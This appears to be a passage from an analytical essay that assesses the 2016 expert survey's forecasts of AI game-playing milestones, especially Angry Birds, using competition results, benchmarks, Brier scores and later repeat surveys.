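Progress seems to have been slow by then. In 2018, the previous year's version of Eagle's Wing beat the team's new version and won the competition. In 2021, a copy of the 2019 BamBirds, adjusted to explore more, beat the 2021 version in the final by 257,330 points to 168,290. The 2021 version had won their previous round by 312,910 to 270,200, so the final doesn't show that the newer program was worse. But if two more years of work had made it much stronger, its advantage should have been clearer.

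On a strict reading, none of these programs comes close to meeting the survey's milestone. The milestone requires a program to beat the best human players, and these programs failed the much easier test of beating whichever conference guests wanted to play in the challenge.

### Physical-reasoning tests based on the game

Researchers have also used Angry Birds to find out what programs fail to understand. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) presents a test with 15 kinds of physical situation, scored so that random play is 0 and the average human is 100. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), the models tested scored at most 14. Models given a list of objects did notably better than those working from the image, so part of the difficulty is reading the screen.

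The Phy-Q researchers also ran competition programs on competition levels, and Eagle's Wing and Datalab each passed only 20%. Wolter and colleagues report that BamBirds solved 99 of 131 competition levels when it had five minutes for each, or about four tries. The difference may be due to the programs, the levels or the number of tries. To meet the survey's milestone, a program must also clear levels more efficiently than the best players, who finish with birds to spare.

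*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 general-purpose AI models on 34 levels from the game's first chapter, and they did poorly. Each model saw a screenshot and a list of the available birds, then chose an angle and a strength for each shot. It had one attempt at each level.

| Player | Levels solved (of 34) | Success rate | Total stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shots | 6 | 17.65% | 14 |
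| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model | 14 | 41.18% | 27 |
| Non-expert human | 22 | 64.71% | 44 |

The models could sometimes hit an exposed pig but rarely planned a shot that would bring down a whole structure. Several earned about as many stars per solved level as the human, who averaged two. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the models can shoot precisely but cannot reliably predict what will happen next.

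This test was easier than the milestone because the human was not an expert and the models may have read guides to the levels, which were old ones from a famous game. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier and far stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are poor evidence of what was feasible in mid-2026. In March 2026, *ICPRL* (2026) still used the same game to test whether models could apply what they had learned from other physics puzzles, but the small open models it started from solved only 18% to 26% of the levels.

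### Did a well-resourced lab ever try?

The main argument for counting the milestone as feasible is that no leading lab seriously attempted it. When Grace noted in April 2020 that programs hadn't reached human level at Angry Birds, Niel Bowerman replied that perhaps no major lab with enough computing power had tried. He wondered whether a program like Agent57 or MuZero would beat people if trained on the game. Levermore marks the milestone as unmet on his strict reading, but thinks this is mainly because no lab made a serious attempt. A commenter on his post considered the game ideal for reinforcement learning, since the inputs are simple and the score shows how good each shot was.

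Wolter and colleagues know about the survey's forecast but are pessimistic that a program will come close to human performance soon. They think the problem is how people build these programs. A typical program reads the screen, describes the scene, makes a plan and then fires. If the shot fails, the program can't go back and check whether it misread the scene, chose a bad plan or aimed badly. To support this, they compared two versions of BamBirds. One considered risky shots only when it found no other options, and failed on 32 of the 131 levels. The other always considered them and failed on 36. A difference of four levels is too small to support much of a conclusion about AI in general.

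The poor results of reinforcement learning are weak evidence against Bowerman's suggestion, because the attempts were small. DQ-Birds trained on about 115,000 situations, while DeepMind's Atari program MEME made at least 50 million decisions per game, more than 400 times as many. The comparison is rough, since an Angry Birds level takes only a few decisions, but DQ-Birds was hardly a test of what these methods can do with a big lab's resources.

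The competition's software also makes learning slow. The game runs in a web browser at normal speed, so one copy completes only about 600 attempts a day. AIhub's *Utilizing generative adversarial networks for stable structure generation in Angry Birds* (2023) adds that the levels are too few and too similar to train good programs.

A rich lab could deal with both problems. Researchers already have a clone of the game, and since 2016 a companion contest has produced programs that generate levels for it. A lab could run thousands of copies of such a clone and train a program on millions of levels. It could vary the weights and friction from level to level, so that the program learned to choose shots that work even when its predictions are slightly off, and then adjust the program using the real game.

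This plan's weak point is that the clone differs from the real game, the same problem that hurt IHSEV. But the lab would have a year to measure the difference, and the program would only have to choose better shots than people, who can't predict every falling block either.

No leading lab is known to have tried this by December 2026, whether with reinforcement learning, a language model or an agent that writes its own game-playing program. CoG 2025's *LLMs4PCG Competition* describes a competition in which language models build Angry Birds levels shaped like letters but don't play them.

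### What an open contest can show

A winning entry would have settled the question, because a leading lab could certainly do what a university team can. The failed entries are good evidence that the game is harder than the respondents thought, and that neither hand-written rules nor a simple simulator is enough, but they don't show what a large team could do in a year with far more computing power.

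The AIBIRDS entrants had few resources. BamBirds relies heavily on student projects and theses. The competition's computers had 4 gigabytes of memory until 2017, when the organisers doubled it because AngryBNU needed more. Some teams that used machine learning gave up after poor results, so the contest also lost people working on the approach a leading lab would most likely use.

Small teams aren't always at such a disadvantage. University researchers built DeepStack and Libratus, and poker programs soon took little computing power to train. If Angry Birds needed only one clever idea, one of the dozens of teams that entered over the years might well have found it. Their failure suggests the task needs a large engineering effort, a new method or both. If it needs a new method, a well-funded lab could also have failed.

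Grace also noticed that the contest's website cited the survey as a reason to do better. The forecast may therefore have encouraged the attempts people now use to judge it. That would have made success more likely, so it doesn't explain why the forecast dates were missed. The survey probably had little effect on the large labs, since none is known to have entered.

On the lenient reading, the milestone was more likely than not feasible by mid-2022. The methods behind MuZero and Agent57 were public by then, and a lab would have had until mid-2023 to build the training levels and close the gap with the real game. The case is weaker for the aggregate date of mid-2019, because DeepMind had not yet published either program. Nobody seems to have measured how well the best human players do on new levels, so it is unclear how much better than BamBirds a program would have to be.

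On the strict reading, the respondents who named years were wrong about a forecast they held with 90% confidence, and the extra year for development ended in mid-2023. The other group's 90% forecast for mid-2026 has also not been met so far, but a lab could still show by mid-2027 that the task was feasible in time.

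## Scoring exercises and repeat surveys

In 2023, Levermore and Alexander each graded all 32 of the survey's milestones, and both found the 2016 forecasts about right overall. Neither gave a separate result for games. The seven game forecasts can score excellently or poorly, depending on the grading date and a few disputed verdicts. Researchers answered many of the same questions again in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and those answers make it less clear how much thought respondents gave the 2016 dates.

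### How a Brier score works

A Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. Each forecast has a stated probability *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For *n* forecasts, the score is the average squared gap:

Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. Levermore adds that picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

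Squaring the gaps penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a forecaster says 90% instead of 50%, their score for that event improves by 0.24 if it happens and worsens by 0.56 if it doesn't. Saying 90% therefore improves the score on average only if the event has more than a 70% chance of happening.

The score also depends on how predictable the events were, so 0.2 could be poor for one set of questions and very good for another. It is most informative when compared with the score of another forecast of the same events.

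### Levermore's score for all 32 milestones

Levermore compared what public systems had done by February 2023 with forecasts from the respondents who named years. The comparison used their forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which left an extra year for development.

Most milestones had no forecast for that point, so he used the probability from the latest forecast date that had passed. For example, a milestone given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as a 10% forecast. If the 10% date had not yet passed, he rounded up to 10%.

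He judged that AI had met ten milestones, with 90% confidence that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated by eye that the respondents had expected about nine. Drawing straight lines between their median answers gives 9.2, which is close to his estimate.

| Chance the respondents gave | Milestones | Met, by Levermore's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
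| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is 0.21. The first version of his post for Rethink Priorities gave 0.19, before he changed two verdicts. He moved StarCraft II from met to unmet and the milestone on explaining a program's moves from unmet to met, so the number met stayed at ten. The StarCraft II change had no effect on the Brier score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole increase came from the explanation milestone, which respondents had given only a 10% chance, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

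A score of 0.21 is slightly better than the score from giving every milestone a 50% chance. A respondent could have earned it without being able to tell the easy milestones from the hard ones, by giving each of the 32 a 31% chance. Choosing 31% relies on knowing that AI would meet ten of them, which nobody knew in 2016, so this isn't a fair comparison.

### Would other dates have done better?

No other group had forecast the same milestones in 2016, so Levermore invented some rivals by moving all the respondents' dates later or sooner.

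| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Score recalculated from his table |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The last column applies his stated rounding to the medians and verdicts he printed. His own figures for the later dates seem to treat every chance under 10% as zero, which makes a late forecaster look worse. The actual forecasts score best in both columns, but the recalculated differences are so small that two or three changed verdicts could reverse them.

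He also shuffled the forecasts, giving each milestone the dates forecast for another. The shuffled set scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one in nine shuffles would have matched or beaten the real forecasts. The respondents probably had some idea of the order, but this test is weak evidence for it.

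Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the respondents expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. His counts support this view for games. By the straight-line method, the respondents expected 3.3 of the seven game milestones to be met, and he counted one. They expected 5.8 of the other 25, and he counted nine. The totals were close, at nine expected and ten met, because the two errors were in opposite directions.

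### Alexander's count of early and late milestones

Alexander used a simpler test in June 2023. If people name the dates by which events have a 50% chance of happening, about half the events should happen before those dates and half after. He found that the respondents had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which suggests no overall bias.

The six that beat their dates included transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, but none of the seven about playing games. StarCraft II, Angry Birds and Atari in twenty minutes were all overdue, while poker arrived on time. (By the dates in his table, at least seven milestones were late, but two of those missed by only a year, so he may have been lenient with one.)

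Alexander also checked the respondents' 10% and 90% dates and found that only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside that range. If Agent57 counts, the full set of Atari games would be another, because Agent57 came more than a year before that milestone's 10% date. Alexander lists the Atari milestone as beating "the best human Atari players", which is harder than beating professional game testers, the survey's standard.

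Three more of the respondents' 50% dates for games have passed since Alexander wrote: Go at the end of 2024, and the two ten-year milestones in mid-2026. On a strict reading, one game milestone was on time and six are overdue as of December 2026. On the lenient reading, the full set of Atari games came about six years early, but Go, Atari in twenty minutes and the unfamiliar computer game still missed their dates. Neither reading shows the even balance for games that Alexander found across all 32 milestones.

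### How far the graders disagree

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also judged which of the 2016 milestones AI had reached. Their verdicts are useful because two of the group, Zhang and Dafoe, had helped run the original survey.

| Milestone | Grace, April 2020 | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Levermore, 2023 | Alexander, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Unsure | Met | Met | Met |
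| All Atari games | Probably feasible | Met | Not met | Not met |
| StarCraft II | – | Not met | Met, then changed to not met | Not met |
| Angry Birds | Not yet at human level | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Atari in twenty minutes | – | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Unfamiliar computer game | – | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Go | – | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The graders clearly disagree on only one game milestone, the full set of Atari games, because they differ on whether 57 benchmark games can represent the full set. The only other real difference was Levermore's first verdict on StarCraft II, which he later dropped. Zhang and colleagues agreed with the other graders on StarCraft II, although they wrongly described AlphaStar as playing from video.

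This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the 2022 and 2023 verdicts rest mainly on what labs had publicly done, so the graders could all have made the same mistake about what was feasible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Angry Birds may have been feasible but untried by any large group.

### A score for the seven games alone

The table below scores the game milestones by Levermore's verdicts, first with his rounding and then with straight lines between the median answers.

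| Milestone | Verdict | Rounded forecast | Score | Straight-line forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Met | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Angry Birds | Not met | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.64 |
| StarCraft II | Not met | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
| Atari in twenty minutes | Not met | 50% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.29 |
| Go | Not met | 10% | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 |
| All Atari games | Not met | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
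| Unfamiliar computer game | Not met | 10% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.02 |
| **All seven** | **1 met** | **2.7 expected** | **0.11** | **3.3 expected** | **0.19** |

With Levermore's rounding, the games score about 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the other 25 milestones. This is surprising, since the respondents expected 2.7 game milestones to be met and only one was. The score is low because all four of the confident forecasts, at 10% or 90%, were right. The three disappointments were all forecast at 50%, which gets the same score whether or not the milestone is met.

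Levermore's rounding improved the respondents' score on games a great deal, although he thought it was unfair to them. They gave the Angry Birds milestone a 50% chance of being met within four years and 90% within six, so their forecast for five and a half years was surely closer to 80% than to 50%. Across all 32 milestones, the rounding makes almost no difference, since interpolating between the forecasts with straight lines instead gives a score of 0.22.

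The disputed verdicts affect the score by very different amounts. If Agent57 met the Atari milestone, the score roughly doubles from 0.11 to about 0.23, because the respondents had given that milestone only a 10% chance by then. The score stays at 0.11 even if AlphaStar met the StarCraft II milestone.

### Scoring the ten-year answers

The forecasts for mid-2026 are a better test because they include the respondents who named probabilities, whose ten-year answers need no rounding. The median answers from respondents who named years imply a 90% probability for poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft II and Atari in twenty minutes, and 50% for the other three if Go is rounded down from about 55%.

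On a strict reading, only poker counts as feasible by mid-2026, and only if matches against professionals are accepted as sufficient. On a lenient reading, the full set of Atari games, StarCraft II and Angry Birds also count, and the twenty-minute Atari task narrowly counts.

| Milestones counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Score of respondents who named probabilities | Score of respondents who named years |
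|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Poker | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Poker and all Atari games | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Those two, StarCraft II and Angry Birds | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Those four and Atari in twenty minutes | 0.12 | 0.11 |

If only poker counts, both groups would have done better by saying 50% to everything. The respondents who named years did especially badly, because three of their four 90% forecasts failed. On the most generous set of verdicts, both groups scored well, with almost equal results.

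The Atari dispute, which doubled the earlier score, doesn't affect these scores because both groups gave the full set of Atari games a 50% chance by mid-2026. Whether the twenty-minute milestone was feasible matters much more. The two groups are nearly tied if it was, but those who named probabilities did clearly better if it wasn't. No lab is known to have attempted it, so its feasibility is a guess.

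### What seven milestones can show

If the probabilities in the fixed-years answers were right and the seven outcomes were independent, AI had about a 3% chance of reaching at most one milestone by mid-2026. For the fixed-probabilities answers, the chance was about 1 in 2,000. So if the strict verdicts are right, even this small sample is strong evidence that the respondents who named years were overconfident about games. By contrast, the result at Levermore's grading date, when one milestone had been met and 2.7 were expected, had about a 12% chance of arising by luck.

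But the outcomes were not independent. The large labs' interest in games faded after about 2019, and a lab that had moved on to language models was unlikely to return to Angry Birds or to playing StarCraft II from video. This one change in research priorities, which respondents had been told to ignore, could therefore explain several of the misses.

The scores also belong to medians and not to people, since nobody in the survey forecast all seven games.

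### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers again in late 2019 and sent a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 to people who had missed some questions. They analysed forecasts from 296 new respondents and contacted the 2016 respondents again.

In a repeat survey, researchers asked experts when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible, so that graders could settle the answer more easily. This standard is harder to meet because a lab has to choose to do the task and then announce it. The experts must therefore have become more optimistic if their forecast date still moved earlier, but a later date may only mean that they were allowing for labs' lack of interest.

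Of the seven games, the new respondents forecast only Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games. Zhang and colleagues left out poker because they considered that milestone already met. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers. The 2016 team had averaged everyone's curves, whereas Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve and drew a single curve from those medians. The two medians can come from different people, so the curve may match nobody's answers.

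| Milestone | 2016 answers, original method | 2016 answers, new method | 2019 answers, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | 2020.6 | 2022.8 |
| Poker | Start of 2020 | Mid-2021 | Not asked |
| All Atari games | Early 2025 | Late 2033 | 2024 |

The Atari row shows that an aggregate date can depend heavily on how the analyst combines the answers. The same 38 answers from 2016 give an even chance by early 2025 with the old method and by late 2033 with the new one. Agent57 was five years ahead of the first date and more than 13 years ahead of the second.

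The Atari date also moved about nine years closer between the two surveys, despite the harder question. Atari was one of only three milestones with a statistically significant change, and only on one of the two tests that Zhang and colleagues used. DeepMind published Agent57 about half a year after most respondents had answered, so even the more optimistic group's forecast was four years too late. The Angry Birds date moved about two years later, which is hard to interpret because the change of question could explain it.

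The researchers calculated from the 2016 answers that AI should have reached 3.9 milestones by January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven. They counted two, both games: poker and the full set of Atari games. A year later, Levermore counted ten, only one of them a game. Language models had improved greatly by then, but he was also more willing than the researchers to accept that they had met a milestone, and less willing to accept that Agent57 had met the Atari one.

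### Dates that moved as fast as the calendar

AI Impacts asked the original "feasible" question again in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. Grace and colleagues report that they kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. The new dates for games come from Alexander's comparison, with his 2016 date for StarCraft II corrected to 2021 in the table.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | Years away | 50% date in 2022 | Years away | Date moved by |
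|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 3 | 2027 | 5 | 8 years |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 4 | 2024 | 2 | 4 years |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 5 | 2025 | 3 | 4 years |
| Atari in twenty minutes | 2021 | 5 | 2027 | 5 | 6 years |
| Go | 2024.5 | 8.5 | 2032 | 10 | 7.5 years |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 10 | 2027 | 5 | 1 year |
| Unfamiliar computer game | 2026 | 10 | 2032 | 10 | 6 years |

The median forecast date for games slipped by six years in the six years between the surveys, so the typical game milestone seemed no closer in the later survey. Across all 32 milestones, the median slip was three years. Poker's date slipped the most, to 2027, although Pluribus had beaten professionals three years before the later survey.

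Alexander graded the 2022 answers much more harshly than those from 2016. By his count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none came later or on time. Eight of the nine came before the respondents' 10% dates. The order in which they expected the tasks barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which AI achieved them.

The next round, in October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task. These respondents still expected Angry Birds first among the seven games, followed by poker, StarCraft II, Atari in twenty minutes, all Atari games, the unfamiliar computer game and Go. They put the 50% date for all seven within ten years, by 2033.

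Forecasts for AI in general moved much earlier in the 14 months between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. But when Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds, they found no statistically significant change in the forecasts for any of the seven games. The largest difference was 2.4 years, for the unfamiliar computer game.

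### Did respondents just name a distance that sounded reasonable?

Alexander suspects that most respondents gave a number of years that expressed how hard a task sounded, such as about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a very hard one, instead of working out when it would become feasible. He compares this to Platt's Law, an old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. If people always express "hard but not impossible" as six years, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022, and how accurate they seem will depend on when they were asked.

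The 2016 medians fit this idea well. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median 50% date among respondents who named years was exactly ten years. Playing every Atari game, playing an unfamiliar game, assembling any LEGO set and reading a text aloud like a voice actor all had the same three medians of 5, 10 and 15 years. These tasks have little in common, so it would be a coincidence if careful thought about each had led to identical dates. However, medians of small groups tend to land on round numbers even if some members have thought hard.

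The slipping dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a task has a 13% chance of becoming feasible in any given year, which gives it about a 50% chance of happening within five years. If it still hasn't happened six years later, the right forecast is again five years. For a task nobody has done, a sensible forecaster might therefore move the predicted date one year later for every year that passes. Five of the seven games are such tasks, including both whose dates slipped by exactly six years.

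In the repeat survey, the expected wait fell by two years for StarCraft II and by five years for the full set of Atari games, which is reasonable after AlphaStar and Agent57. It also fell for Angry Birds, although the yearly competition had given little reason for optimism.

The poker result is the hardest to explain, because the predicted wait grew from three years to five even after a program had beaten top professionals. Several explanations are possible besides the one Alexander favours.

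**The question may have confused people.** Respondents who knew about Pluribus might have assumed that nobody would ask about a solved problem, and that the question therefore meant something harder. A few did answer zero for tasks AI had already achieved, so it was possible to take the question at face value. Alexander argues against this explanation by pointing to five milestones that his judges thought ChatGPT had met three months after the survey. Respondents had put these four to ten years away, even though they weren't trick questions. This shows that respondents were bad at predicting language models, but not that they understood the poker question, since they could have looked up Pluribus but not ChatGPT.

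The respondents may have read the wording strictly. Pluribus never played a tournament, so a careful reader could consider the World Series milestone still open. But someone who knew how little Pluribus had cost would then expect a rich lab to reach the milestone quickly. A forecast of five years makes sense only if the respondent was predicting when a lab would choose to try, despite the instruction to ignore this. That mistake is easy to make, and it would also push back the forecast dates for other games that labs had abandoned.

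Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, and the first group may simply have known more about games. Two findings suggest otherwise, though neither is decisive. When Zhang and colleagues went back to the 2016 respondents in 2019, those who named years gave longer timelines for their milestones than they had before (*p* = 0.041). However, another test found no significant difference, and the change in wording to "achieved and made public" could account for the result. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared researchers from the original survey's two conferences with researchers from four other venues. The two groups' dates differed by about half a year or less for six of the seven games, and by 4.5 years for the full set of Atari games.

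Ignorance seems at least as likely as any of these explanations. The surveys assigned tasks at random, so most of the people who answered the poker question probably worked on something else, and many may never have heard of Pluribus. They would have had little to go on except how hard the task sounds, which leads back to Alexander's explanation. A small, unlucky sample can't be the whole reason, because about 250 people answered the question in 2023, and the 50% date for poker was still in the future, four years after Pluribus.
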